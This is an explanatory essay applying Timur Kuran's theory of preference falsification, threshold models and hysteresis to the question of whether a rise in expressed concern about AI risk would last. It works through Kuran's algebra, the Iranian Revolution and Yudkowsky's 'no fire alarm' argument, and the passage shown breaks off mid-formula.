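# Preference falsification and AI risk: would a shift in expressed concern last, and how would it be remembered?

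## What people think, what they say, and why the difference matters for AI risk

Preference falsification is publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social pressure. The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987 and built a theory of public opinion around it. Kuran argues that what people say about a question can come to differ greatly from what they think, so an opinion that few people hold can look unshakeable and can collapse within months. The theory grew out of the study of politics and revolutions. It is also relevant to AI risk concern, the stated view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. More people came to voice this view in 2026.

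The bookseller Menrva Books introduces Kuran's work with a dinner guest who finds the food bland but tells the host it is good. The guest's private preference, as Kuran (1989) defined the term in *Sparks and prairie fires*, is the position he would take in a secret ballot. His public preference is what he tells the host. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes Kuran's later book, which defines a private preference as what a person would express "in the absence of social pressures". The two definitions are nearly the same, since nobody sees how a person votes in a secret ballot.

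Kuran defines preference falsification fairly narrowly. Someone who merely keeps quiet is censoring himself, while falsification takes more of a performance. A voter who drops a hopeless favourite for the second-best candidate isn't falsifying his preference either, because he has no audience to please. The term doesn't imply blame. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a man who would keep his money if he decided at home, but who donates to charity when someone asks him at a party. Most readers will think his public preference is the better one, and he may agree.

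A person taking a position in public weighs what Kuran calls reputational utility, the social gains or losses from taking that position, against the discomfort of compromising their integrity. As a side gains supporters, the balance shifts in its favor because more people can offer approval for joining it. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of others they must expect to see on the new side before they publicly join it.

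A change in one person's threshold can determine whether a whole crowd acts. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One will riot even if nobody else does, the next will riot once one person has started, the next once two have, and so on up to a last person who waits for 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who waits for one is replaced by someone who waits for two, the first person still breaks a window but nobody joins. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the crowds differ by only one person.

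Each crowd ends at an equilibrium, a point where nobody has a reason to change sides given what everyone else is doing. For opinion, the equilibrium is a level of expressed opinion, the sum of everyone's public preferences. An equilibrium is stable if opinion returns to it after a small disturbance. A population can have more than one stable equilibrium, with a tipping point between two of them. Expressed opinion moves to the higher equilibrium if people expect it to be above the tipping point, and to the lower one if they expect it to be below.

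When opinion has two stable points, where it settles depends on its history. Suppose the founder of a firm insists on neckties and everyone wears one. The founder retires, and his successor doesn't care about ties. The employees may well keep wearing them, because each expects the others to and nobody wants to be the first without one. This is hysteresis, in which undoing the cause of a shift does not undo the shift. The shift reverses only if the cause falls further, here perhaps to a boss who mocks ties. Kuran does not use the word, but in his 1989 model people form their expectations after a disturbance from the state of opinion they already know, so opinion settles at the nearest stable point even when a very different one is available.

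The last term, retrospective rewriting, means changing one's account of what one used to believe, or when one came to believe it, after opinion has shifted. People may do this knowingly or because they honestly misremember. The New Republic's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a review of Kuran's book, quotes a Hungarian as saying, a year after the fall of communism, "Today, you can't find a Communist anywhere." Sincere communists may have been hiding their old convictions, or people who had never believed may have stopped pretending, and what Hungarians said that year could not show which.

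### Where the theory came from

Kuran began with two papers in 1987, one on "chameleon voters" and the other on policies that survive although a secret ballot would reject them. In the 1989 paper, Kuran asked why revolutions look inevitable afterwards when almost nobody saw them coming. Kuran's best example was Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, CIA analysts concluded in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would ride out the unrest. As late as that December, weeks before the Shah left, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out.

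Kuran's explanation was that Iranians had hidden their discontent from the regime and from one another. They could all see that the Shah had public support, but few could tell how much of it was pretence. The paper appeared in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell. In 1991 Kuran applied the same reasoning to Eastern Europe in a second paper. His 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, extended the theory to the Indian caste system and to racial policy in the United States.

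Kuran built on the older idea of a threshold, which Granovetter had taken from Thomas Schelling, an economist who had modelled how neighbourhoods segregate as residents leave in response to other residents leaving. Schelling treated the idea more generally in a book published in 1978, the same year as Granovetter's article. His main finding, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, was that a single population may have several equilibria. Kuran added the gap between people's private and public views, which gives a reason why even the participants misjudge how close they are to a shift. He also took into account the discomfort of lying about one's views. In an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, people join a revolution as soon as they stand to gain from joining. In Kuran's version, those who privately liked the Shah most hold out longest, because pretending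 is hardest for them, and some of the Shah's supporters did hold out after he had fallen.

A theory of hidden opinions and unforeseeable upheavals is hard to test because almost any surprise can be made to fit it afterwards. Kuran replied in a 1995 article that a rival theory could refute his by accurately predicting future revolutions and their timing. That is a fair challenge, but it tests only the claim that revolutions are unforeseeable. Finding out whether people are hiding their views in a given case requires some way to compare what they say in private with what they say in front of others.

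### Beliefs, and honest persuasion

Concern about AI risk is mostly a belief about how likely a harm is, with preferences about policy attached, so the term "preference falsification" does not obviously fit it. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein addressed this problem in a 1999 article on public scares over pollution and other hazards. They use "knowledge falsification" for publicly misstating one's private judgment of a risk. For example, an official who has read the data and thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still call it dangerous in speeches, to avoid looking callous if public opinion turns. If the official also votes for a clean-up they don't want, that is preference falsification. The two usually go together, because people need reasons to back up a feigned preference.

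The same person can also face opposite pressures from different audiences. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to sceptical advisers and then exaggerates it to reporters who want an alarming story, so neither audience hears her real estimate. An AI researcher with a sceptical department and an anxious public is in much the same position. The secret-ballot test needs only a small change to cover this case, with private belief defined as the probability the researcher would write on an anonymous form.

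In the 1989 model, private preferences stay fixed while people decide what to say. Beliefs about risk do change, because most people have never investigated the risk and take their view from others. A shift in expressed opinion may therefore be the result of honest persuasion. In what Kuran and Sunstein call a purely informational cascade, each person accepts a claim because others seem to accept it, which gives the next person one more reason. In a reputational cascade, people go along to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they think.

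In practice, sincere and pretended concern reinforce each other. Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State at the centre of a toxic-waste scare. Two residents say the place is dangerous. A third doubts it but agrees aloud, so as not to seem stupid or heartless. A fourth hears all three and becomes sincerely afraid, partly because of the third resident's pretence. They think this mixture is normal and that purely informational cascades are the exception.

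Whether a shift lasts depends partly on how much of it is persuasion and how much is pretence. If people have only been pretending, a secret ballot would show it, and they would voice their old opinions again if the pressure changed enough. If they have been persuaded, there is no hidden opposition to surface, but Kuran and Sunstein warn that a view that spread on little information may give way to a small shock. Pretence can also become conviction, because when nobody voices doubts, people stop hearing the arguments for them and eventually stop having the doubts.

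Preference falsification can occur whether or not the danger is real, and a person can feign either concern or calm about a real one. Kuran and Sunstein wrote mainly about scares they thought were overblown, but they note that the same process can also hide a grave risk.

### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had the second possibility in mind. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, about why people put off acting on the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The essay starts with a psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone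 reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even once the smoke made them cough.

This failure is usually called pluralistic ignorance, which means misjudging what other people think. Each student tries to look calm while checking the others, sees calm faces, and concludes that the others aren't worried. Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he cannot recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire. He argues that people leave anyway because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

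Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm. Experts can badly misjudge how soon their own inventions will arrive. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he helped to achieve it. People can also dismiss any AI milestone by saying the task turned out to be easier than they had thought, as many did with chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. The signs that prominent researchers said would convince them, such as knowing how to build AGI with existing tools, would come too late to serve as a warning. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI even odds of arriving within some number of years and agreed on the right response. If that makes acting feel easier, readers were hesitating for some reason other than the odds.

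That thought experiment is the best part of the essay, but some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine learning researchers whose median-style forecast for full automation was 121 years under one wording and 44 under another, and he takes the gap as a sign that people were giving socially acceptable numbers. A reader commenting under the essay offered a more ordinary explanation, which seems at least as likely. The group that gave the longer forecast had just dated the automation of a series of jobs, and may have pushed the last answer out to stay consistent. Another reader noted that schools drill children to obey fire alarms, so habit may explain part of the response that Yudkowsky attributes to common knowledge. Neither objection undermines the smoke-filled room experiment, but it shows how strangers behave over a few minutes, which is different from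 how a profession argues about its own future over decades.

Yudkowsky's terms, pluralistic ignorance and common knowledge, are close to Kuran's idea but not the same. Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about what other people think, while falsification is misrepresenting one's own view. The students in the smoke did both, since each one's feigned calm misled the other two. But a person can know that his neighbours are pretending and still go along, because he would be penalised for speaking. A published poll can correct a misjudgment of what others think, but it does much less when a penalty keeps people quiet. In Kuran's model, news of hidden support sets off a shift only if enough people would speak up once they expected others to.

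### Whether it would last, and how people would remember it

Yudkowsky was explaining why people wait. Kuran's theory is more useful for explaining what happens once many of them stop waiting, because the social pressure can change direction. Someone who kept quiet about a worry in 2017 can voice it once worry is respectable. By then, a colleague who thinks the danger is exaggerated may have a reason to pretend to agree. The events that set off a shift toward open concern about AI could fade, or the people who championed it could lose influence. Whether the shift would then last depends on how many people changed their minds and how many changed only what they say, and on how far each expects the others to hold firm.

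People may also misremember the shift. Kuran expected that after a revolution many people would claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did, because it would then be prudent to say so. Even honest people are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once they know it. Yudkowsky similarly complains that histories of technology present a tidy sequence of signs that nobody at the time knew how to interpret.

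How people remember a shift in expressed concern affects whether they expect it to last. If enough people come to believe that they were always worried, the change will look like a long-held conviction slowly becoming public, even if it depended on a few accidents. Kuran thought that people living under a new consensus would tend to underestimate the chance of a reversal, just as they had underestimated the chance of the shift itself. Misremembering the shift in this way makes that mistake easier.

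## How the same private views can support opposite public opinions

Kuran argues that people misjudge how firm a consensus is because the same private views could support more than one public outcome. His 1989 paper derives this with some short algebra, starting from one person's choice between two public positions.

### One person's choice

Kuran puts every possible social order on a line from 0 to 1. A government stands at 0 and an opposition at 1, and neither will move. Everyone else has a private preference x somewhere on the line and has to choose a public preference y. The paper is about revolutions, but 0 and 1 can stand for the old and new positions on any public question. For AI risk, 0 could be the view that warnings of catastrophe are overblown, and 1 the view that they are sound.

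A person with private preference x who takes public position y gets the utility

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R(y) is reputational utility. It equals f(s) for someone who backs the old position and F(S) for someone who backs the new one, where s and S are the shares of people publicly on each side. Each function rises with its share, because supporters of a cause give each other company and a sense of importance. N(y | x) is the utility of integrity, which depends on the distance between what a person says (y) and what they think (x), and is highest when y = x.

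The formula has no term for what a person would gain from living under a different social order. One person among millions has almost no influence over which order wins, so Kuran assumes that people take the outcome as given and weigh only approval against integrity.

People have to choose before they know how many others will join, so they go by the share they expect to see on the new side, Sₑ. If everybody backs one side or the other, they expect a share of 1 − Sₑ on the old side. The two options are then worth:

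- old position: f(1 − Sₑ) + N(1 − x)
- new position: F(Sₑ) + N(x)

A person is indifferent when the two are equal, which rearranges to

N(x) − N(1 − x) = f(1 − Sₑ) − F(Sₑ)

The left side is the gain in integrity from taking the new position, and it rises with x. The right side is the social advantage of the old position, and it falls as Sₑ rises. So the larger people expect the new side to be, the weaker the private preference needed to join it. Solving for x gives a curve that Kuran calls the threshold function, x(Sₑ). Everyone whose private preference lies above the curve takes the new position.

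For example, using numbers that are not Kuran's, suppose f(s) = 1 + 2s, F(S) = 1 + 2S and N(z) = 2z. The threshold function is then x(Sₑ) = 1 − Sₑ. If people expect to see 30% on the new side, everyone with a private preference above 0.7 joins it. A person at 0.6 privately leans toward the new position but defends the old one in public until the expected share reaches 40%. A person at 0.4 privately leans toward the old position but will pretend to support the new one once the expected share passes 60%. If integrity mattered twice as much, with N(z) = 4z, the function would be x(Sₑ) = 0.75 − 0.5Sₑ, and each increase in the expected share would lower the threshold by half as much.

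Granovetter defined a threshold as the point where the net benefits of joining begin to exceed the net costs, but, as *Collective Behavior with Endogenous Thresholds* notes, he simply assumed that each person has one. Kuran's formula derives the threshold from factors that include private opinion and fear of disapproval. Two people can therefore have the same threshold because they hold the same opinion, or because one feels strongly and fears disapproval while the other feels mildly and does not fear it.

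### Two outcomes from the same opinions

To get from one person to a population, Kuran uses a function g(x), the share of people whose private preference is greater than x. If people expect a share Sₑ on the new side, the share who actually join it is

S = g(x(Sₑ))

Expressed opinion is in equilibrium when S equals Sₑ, so that people see what they expected to see.

Kuran weights these shares by influence. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but well-placed minority can carry out a revolution. Khomeini worked hard to win over the Shah's army of 700,000, and tried to keep his followers from shooting at soldiers even when soldiers shot at them.

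Kuran begins with a fairly contented society, where only 20% of people have private preferences above 0.5. Suppose a rumour convinces everyone that 70% are about to side with the opposition. At that level of expected support, only people above 0.5 find joining worthwhile, so 20% join. Because this is less than people expected, expectations fall and even fewer people find joining worthwhile. Opposition drops back to zero, the only equilibrium.

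Next, Kuran lets private preferences move toward the opposition, perhaps because of an economic downturn or because television has shown people how other countries are governed. There are now three equilibria. Support for the opposition is stable at 0% and 80%, and 50% is a tipping point. If people expect 40% to support the opposition, fewer than 40% do, and support falls to 0%, but if they expect 60%, more than 60% do, and support rises to 80%.

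Private preferences are the same in both outcomes, which differ only because people expect different levels of public support for the opposition from each other. A secret ballot would give the same result in the society where nobody publicly supports the opposition and in the one where 80% do.

In a third case, supporting the opposition also becomes more rewarding, say because foreign money lets it do more for its members. The tipping point falls to 0.2 and the upper equilibrium rises to 1, where everyone publicly backs the opposition, including people who privately prefer the government. Again, the same private preferences can support either extreme.

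Some hidden disagreement is not enough to produce two outcomes. For that, the curve g(x(Sₑ)) has to cross the line S = Sₑ more than once, which requires it to be steeper than the line somewhere. Differentiating Kuran's equations gives the slope:

slope = h(x) × [f′(1 − Sₑ) + F′(Sₑ)] / [N′(x) + N′(1 − x)]

Here h(x) is the density of people whose private preference is at the threshold, and the primes mark how fast each function rises. At a tipping point the slope is greater than 1, so one more expected supporter brings in more than one actual supporter. A slope this steep is more likely when many people hold similar views near the threshold and when approval depends heavily on the number of supporters, and less likely when people care a lot about integrity. With the simple numbers used earlier, the fraction equals 1, so two outcomes are possible only if private views are more tightly clustered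 than an even spread.

The slope is zero when social pressure does not depend on how many people dissent. If a ruler imposes the same fine on every dissenter, however many there are, and dissenters get no other rewards or penalties, many people may hide their views, but f′ and F′ are zero and there is only one equilibrium. So evidence of preference falsification does not by itself show that public opinion could flip. That also requires evidence that people would speak differently if they expected others to.

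The same pattern of one or three equilibria also appears outside politics. *Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2018) lists models of overharvested animal populations, currency crises and poverty traps that share it, and reduces them all to one equation, dx/dt = −x³ + x + a, where x is the state of the system and a is a slowly changing pressure on it. When a is between about −0.38 and 0.38, the system has two stable states with a tipping point between them; outside that range, it has only one. Likewise, a society can have two possible public opinions for a while and then lose one of them as conditions change.

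### Measuring how close a shift is

Kuran calls his measure of how ready a society is for a shift its revolutionary potential:

S* = [d(S⁻, S⁺) − d(S⁻, S⁻⁺)] / D

S⁻ is the current level of support for the new side, S⁺ is the other stable equilibrium, and S⁻⁺ is the tipping point between them. The letter d stands for the distance between two levels, and D is the largest swing possible, which is 1 in all of Kuran's examples. The measure is thus the size of the potential swing minus the push needed to start it. Kuran works it out for six cases:

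| Case | Current level | Tipping point | Other stable level | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little discontent, costly dissent | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| More discontent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| More discontent and cheaper dissent | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The same discontent, with dissent cheaper still | 1 | none | none | 0 |
| Cheaper dissent, with discontent higher still | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 |
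| Little discontent, much cheaper dissent | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

In four of the six cases nobody publicly supports the opposition, yet the potential ranges from 0 to 0.85. An observer who saw only expressed opinion could not tell these four societies apart. The potential is also 0 where dissent now carries so little penalty that everyone has already changed sides. After a shift, the same formula gives the reversal potential, starting from the new level of support.

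In the last row, dissent has become much easier and universal support for the opposition is now an equilibrium, yet actual support rises only from 0 to 0.05, the nearest stable level.

The measure has a weakness: it subtracts the push needed to start a swing from the size of the swing, though these are different kinds of quantity. A potential of 0.3 could describe a swing of the whole population that needs a push of 0.7, or a swing of 0.35 that needs a push of only 0.05. The second could happen soon even if the first never does. The potential is also hard to calculate because it depends on preferences that people are hiding. Kuran hoped that surveys under development at Germany's Allensbach Institute would make it possible to track. He added that publishing a high figure could set off a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one.

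### Why discontent may not start a shift

In the model, people's expectations, the social rewards for each side, and private preferences can all change. A jump in expectations can start a revolution if a second equilibrium already exists. A change in rewards can both create the second equilibrium and start the move toward it. Kuran argues that a change in private preferences can create the second equilibrium but cannot start the move by itself.

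The reason lies in the position of whoever would have to go first. Take someone at x = 1, who could not favour the new position more strongly. If they expect nobody to join them, they still stay silent whenever

f(1) − F(0) > N(1) − N(0)

The left side is the social penalty for standing alone against a unanimous public. The right side is the most that integrity can be worth. When the inequality holds, nobody will be the first to oppose openly, and making more people discontented doesn't change that, because none of them can be more discontented than x = 1. In Kuran's example, the fifth case in the table, 20% of the population are at x = 1. Open opposition stays at zero, even though a push of just over 15% would bring everyone over to the opposition.

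Kuran uses this to criticise theories that trace revolutions directly to misery. He quotes a Russian revolutionary journal, *Narodnaya Volya*: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry". He also cites a 1972 study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960. The French and Iranian revolutions both followed a loosening of repression, which in the model makes dissent less risky. The Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, to avoid appearing to give in to President Carter's human rights campaign.

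The Russian revolution of February 1917 fits the idea of a jump in expectations. On the day it began, people in Petrograd were queuing for food after rumours of a shortage, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women were leaving their factories to march for Women's Day. Together they formed a visible crowd that none of them had planned, and the monarchy fell within four days. These cases illustrate the model but are weak tests of it, because Kuran chose them knowing how they ended, and a historian can nearly always find some loosened rule or chance gathering shortly before a revolution.

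Kuran's result also covers fewer cases than his wording suggests. It holds when nobody supports the new position in public and even the most convinced person will not go first. If some people already speak out, even a very small change in private preferences can start a shift on its own. Concern about AI risk is the second kind of case, since Yudkowsky and others were voicing it years before it became respectable.

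### Ten people and one changed mind

Suppose ten people are deciding whether to protest, and their thresholds follow the simple rule x(Sₑ) = 1 − Sₑ. Their private preferences are

1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0

so the number of protesters each of them needs to see before joining is

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10

The first person protests alone. The next two would each join if they saw two protesters, but they see only one, so they stay at home, and so does everyone else.

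Now one of the two people at 0.8 becomes slightly more discontented and moves to 0.9. The sequence becomes

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10

This person joins the first protester. Two protesters are enough for a third person to join, three are enough for a fourth, and so on until nine are protesting. The last person stays away because he would join only if all ten were already protesting. The average private preference has risen from 0.53 to 0.54, while the share who protest has risen from 10% to 90%.

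The original ten could also have produced a protest of nine with no change in their views. If they had all expected two protesters, three would have come. If they had expected three, four would have come, and so on up to nine, when everyone who came would have been content to stay. Protests of one and nine are both stable for that group. When one person moved to 0.9, nine became the only possible result.

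Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for a protest to reach everyone. At every level of participation short of the full group, the number of people with thresholds at or below that level must exceed the level itself. The original ten fail at level one, because only one person has a threshold of one or less. The condition depends on how thresholds are spread, and the average can be misleading. If everyone is waiting for one other person, nobody joins. Yet all 100 people in Granovetter's first crowd rioted, although their average threshold was 49.5.

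One person is unlikely to matter this much in a large population, because people do not follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 with thresholds drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. When people sometimes joined too early or held back by mistake, with an average error rate of 3%, the groups converged on full participation within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 did so in about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before.

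Someone in a large crowd will usually join a protest early by accident, which can fill a gap of one or two people. The errors in these simulations never stopped a protest that would otherwise have succeeded. But small errors would probably not close a gap as wide as the one in Kuran's second case, where opposition grows only if people expect more than half the population to support it. The ten-person example is therefore a better guide to a committee or a university department than to national opinion, where the width of the gap matters more than any one person's place in the sequence.

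### Relaxing the assumptions

Kuran allows only two public positions. A person could also say exactly what they think, but Kuran assumes that this earns no reputational utility, since political parties treat free-thinkers harshly, and that nobody finds it worthwhile. If honesty is sometimes the best option, a supporter of the old position will abandon it for their own view when

f(s) < N(1) − N(1 − x)

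This condition does not involve the new side, so an old consensus can unravel, with each departure making the next one easier, while hardly anyone adopts the new position. This seems likely on questions where "I'm not sure" is a respectable answer. Expressed support for the new position would then be a poor guide to how much of the old consensus was left.

Kuran also assumes that everyone has the same reputation and integrity functions, so people speak up in order of how strongly they feel. He acknowledges in a note in *Now out of Never* (1991) that a high threshold may also reflect greater vulnerability to social pressure. A retired scientist with mild worries might then speak before a junior colleague with severe ones. Two equilibria are still possible, because the outcome depends on people's thresholds, whatever their source. But private opinion is harder to infer from who has spoken,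 since some of the most convinced people may still be silent.

In the model, everyone also expects the same share of support, but real people mostly see the opinions of their own acquaintances. In *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, Makowsky and Rubin simulated a population and found less preference falsification when people could see further across their social networks, and more when authority was centralised.

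Differences in what people know could even remove the second equilibrium. Economists study this with "global games", in which each person receives a slightly different and slightly inaccurate signal about how strong a regime is. Brummitt and colleagues note that the single-period versions of these games have only one equilibrium. A small change in conditions can still cause a large swing, but each set of conditions leads to only one outcome, so restoring the old conditions would restore the old opinion. This is the most serious theoretical challenge to the claim that the same private views can support opposite public opinions. The best reply is that public opinion forms over many periods. People can see roughly what others said last year, which gives them a common starting point of the kind Kuran assumes.

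The assumption that people ignore their own effect on the outcome is reasonable for most citizens, but it fails for small groups and for prominent people. In the original group of ten, either of the two people at 0.8 could have turned a protest of one into a protest of nine by joining it. Someone who knew this and cared about the result might well have joined, whatever the social consequences. People who want change and believe that others will follow them have lower thresholds than Kuran's formula gives them, while those who want to keep things as they are and think others are watching will hold out longer. People who could draw others into a protest often fail to act, however, because they would need to know everyone else's thresholds, which people don't announce.

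Lastly, private preferences in the model stay fixed, although a note in *Now out of Never* acknowledges that falsification distorts them over time. In an example from Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a short summary of Kuran's work, someone who has never heard anyone say that women should be as well educated as men may not think of the idea. In the model's terms, g then depends on the level of S that people have lived with. Two societies that began with identical private views and settled at 0 and 0.8 would slowly come to differ in their private views too, and after a generation a secret ballot could reveal the difference.

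## Why a shift in opinion can outlast its cause

Kuran built his model to explain how an established order loses its public support. The equilibria he calculated are also enough to work out what happens if the conditions behind that loss later go away, though he did not do this himself.

### Running the model backwards

Four of Kuran's cases, taken in order, describe the history of one society. At first people are fairly content, and supporting the opposition carries a high social penalty. Discontent then grows, and later the penalty drops twice. Open support stays at 0 until the second drop, because 0 remains a stable equilibrium and everyone expects the silence to continue. The second drop leaves full support as the only equilibrium, and open support jumps from 0 to 1.

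Suppose the same changes are then reversed, last one first. Kuran does not make this calculation, but it uses only his equilibria and his rule that people initially expect the level of support they last saw. When supporting the new side becomes somewhat harder again, support is stable at both 0 and 1, with a tipping point at 0.2. People have just seen unanimous support and expect it to continue, so support stays at 1. When supporting the new side becomes as hard as it originally was, the upper equilibrium falls to 0.8 and the tipping point rises to 0.5. People initially expect full support, but somewhat fewer turn out, and support settles at 0.8. It returns to 0 only when the discontent fades too.

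| Conditions | Support on the way there | Support on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Little discontent, costly dissent | 0 | 0 |
| More discontent, costly dissent | 0 | 0.8 |
| More discontent, cheaper dissent | 0 | 1 |
| More discontent, dissent cheaper still | 1 | 1 |

In the two middle rows, the conditions are the same but public opinion is very different, a pattern called hysteresis. A change in social rewards set off the shift, yet the new side loses only a fifth of its supporters when that change is completely reversed.

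Kuran's numbers also imply that little of the 80% support that remains can be pretence. With the original penalty for dissent, an expected share of 70% is enough to bring in everyone whose private preference is above 0.5. That group was 20% of people in the contented society. In the discontented one it must be between 70% and 80%, or support would not climb from 70% to an equilibrium at 80%. So at least 70% of people privately lean toward the new side, and fewer than 10% are only pretending to. Most of the pretending happens at the other equilibrium, where nobody speaks for the new side although most people privately prefer it.

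In this example, then, the shift that survives is one that most people agree with, while the old order shows how long an unpopular position can last. Kuran called this collective conservatism in 1987, when a community keeps a policy that would lose a secret ballot. By the same mathematics, a new position that has become established can also survive after most people have privately stopped agreeing with it.

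In this sequence the shift ends only when private preferences revert, but a large enough penalty would also end it. Suppose one of the ten potential protesters from the earlier example is protesting, and that the ten will protest only if they see at least 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 others doing so. If the penalty for protesting falls enough that everyone needs one person fewer, the protest grows to ten. If the penalty then returns to its old level, nine stay. If it rises further, until everyone needs one person more than at the start, someone who now needs nine others sees only eight and goes home. The rest then leave in turn until nobody is protesting. The protest grew after a one-step cut in the penalty but ended only after a two-step rise, with no change in anyone's private views.

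The Shah's last year shows that removing grievances late may help little. As the demonstrations grew in 1978, he abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his own former ministers to satisfy the religious opposition. Kuran mentions these concessions to explain that a government can't save itself by adopting its opponents' programme, because nobody would believe a sudden conversion. They are also an example of hysteresis, but only a loose one, because they may have encouraged the protesters by making the Shah look weak.

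### The assumption about expectations

All of this depends on people using the last settled state of opinion as their first guess about the next one. If they started from a different guess, the result could change even if their views and the rewards stayed the same. Suppose the penalty for dissent is back at its original level and 80% of people publicly support the new side. If people believed a rumour that only 40% still did, their expectations would fall below the tipping point of 50%, and support would drop to zero.

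The assumption that people base their expectations on the recent level of support seems reasonable for a question they hear discussed every week. It's weaker for a question that hasn't been discussed for several years, because nobody knows the recent level of support. A prominent person who announces that the mood has changed can also replace the old expectation with a new one, if enough people hear the announcement and know that others heard it. Khomeini did this during the Iranian Revolution by organising strikes and demonstrations to convince the Shah's supporters that the regime was finished, though he privately doubted it.

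Growing discontent could not start the original shift alone, because nobody was willing to speak first. The reverse shift doesn't face this obstacle. When public support is at 0.8, a fifth of the population already defends the old position in public, so anyone who wants to return to it has others to follow. As private opinion slides back, a few more people defect, and each defection makes the next one easier. The upper equilibrium falls and the tipping point rises until they meet, and then support collapses.

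Public support can look healthy until that point. *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* finds a similar delay in its model of changing norms, where members of a majority are slow to change their behaviour after coming round to what used to be the minority opinion.

### How far opinion could swing back

Kuran's measure of revolutionary potential, the size of the possible swing minus the push needed to start it, also works for a counter-revolution. He gives no figures for that case, but they can be calculated. While supporting the new side is still well rewarded, the possible swing back is 1 (from 1 to 0) and the push needed is 0.8 (from 1 down to the tipping point at 0.2), so the reversal potential is 0.2. Once the extra rewards have gone, the possible swing is 0.8 and the push needed is 0.3, so the reversal potential rises to 0.5.

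The potential for a shift is the swing minus the push, which equals the distance from the tipping point to the destination. The potential for a shift and the potential for its reversal therefore always add up to the distance between the two stable levels. They are 0.8 and 0.2 in the first situation, and 0.3 and 0.5 in the second. The current level of support cancels out, so the push needed to overturn a consensus is the better guide to how safe it is. From the first situation to the second, that push falls from 0.8 to 0.3, while expressed support falls only from 100% to 80%.

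An observer would see the smaller change and miss the larger one. Kuran expects most people to make this mistake after a revolution, because overwhelming public support for the new regime hides how many people would change sides if others did. He thinks people stay aware of this danger only while they remember how popular the old regime had seemed and how fast it fell.

The new rulers do remember, and Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions so often turn on their own supporters. Iran's Islamic government executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives in demonstrations against the Shah. It kept the universities closed for two years while professors redesigned their courses, and made criticism of Islam a punishable offence. The crowds that brought down the Shah had included communists, industrialists, Westernised intellectuals and unveiled women, many of whom had much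 to lose under clerical rule. The leftist Mojahedin almost immediately began organising their own strikes and demonstrations, hoping to bring down the new government in the same way. In the model, repression returns society to the conditions where full support is the only equilibrium and the reversal potential is zero. It also prevents the rulers from finding out how many of their supporters are sincere.

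This explanation fits some of Kuran's examples better than others. He also cites the executions of Danton and Robespierre in France and Stalin's killing of nearly all of Lenin's closest comrades. These men had led their revolutions from early on rather than joining late and half-heartedly, and a power struggle among the winners explains their deaths at least as well. Kuran could answer that a popular leader is the person best placed to start another bandwagon, but then the regime fears the leader's following, whether or not anyone is hiding their views.

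### When private views follow public ones

A shift can also last because the hidden opposition gradually disappears, rather than staying intact until the pressure lifts. When people stop hearing objections to a policy, fewer of them think of any, and the policy might eventually win a secret ballot it would once have lost.

Kuran described the process in words, and Galindo-Silva (2026), in *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, turned a version of it into a model. Members of a group choose whether to keep up the habit of examining accepted practice. Doing so means asking awkward questions in ordinary times, when the practice seems to be working. Onlookers cannot tell whether a question comes from a conscientious member or a troublemaker, so they judge by how common each is. If J is the share of members who keep up the habit and ν is the rate at which troublemakers ask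 questions, the chance that a given question came from a troublemaker is

q = ν / (ν + J)

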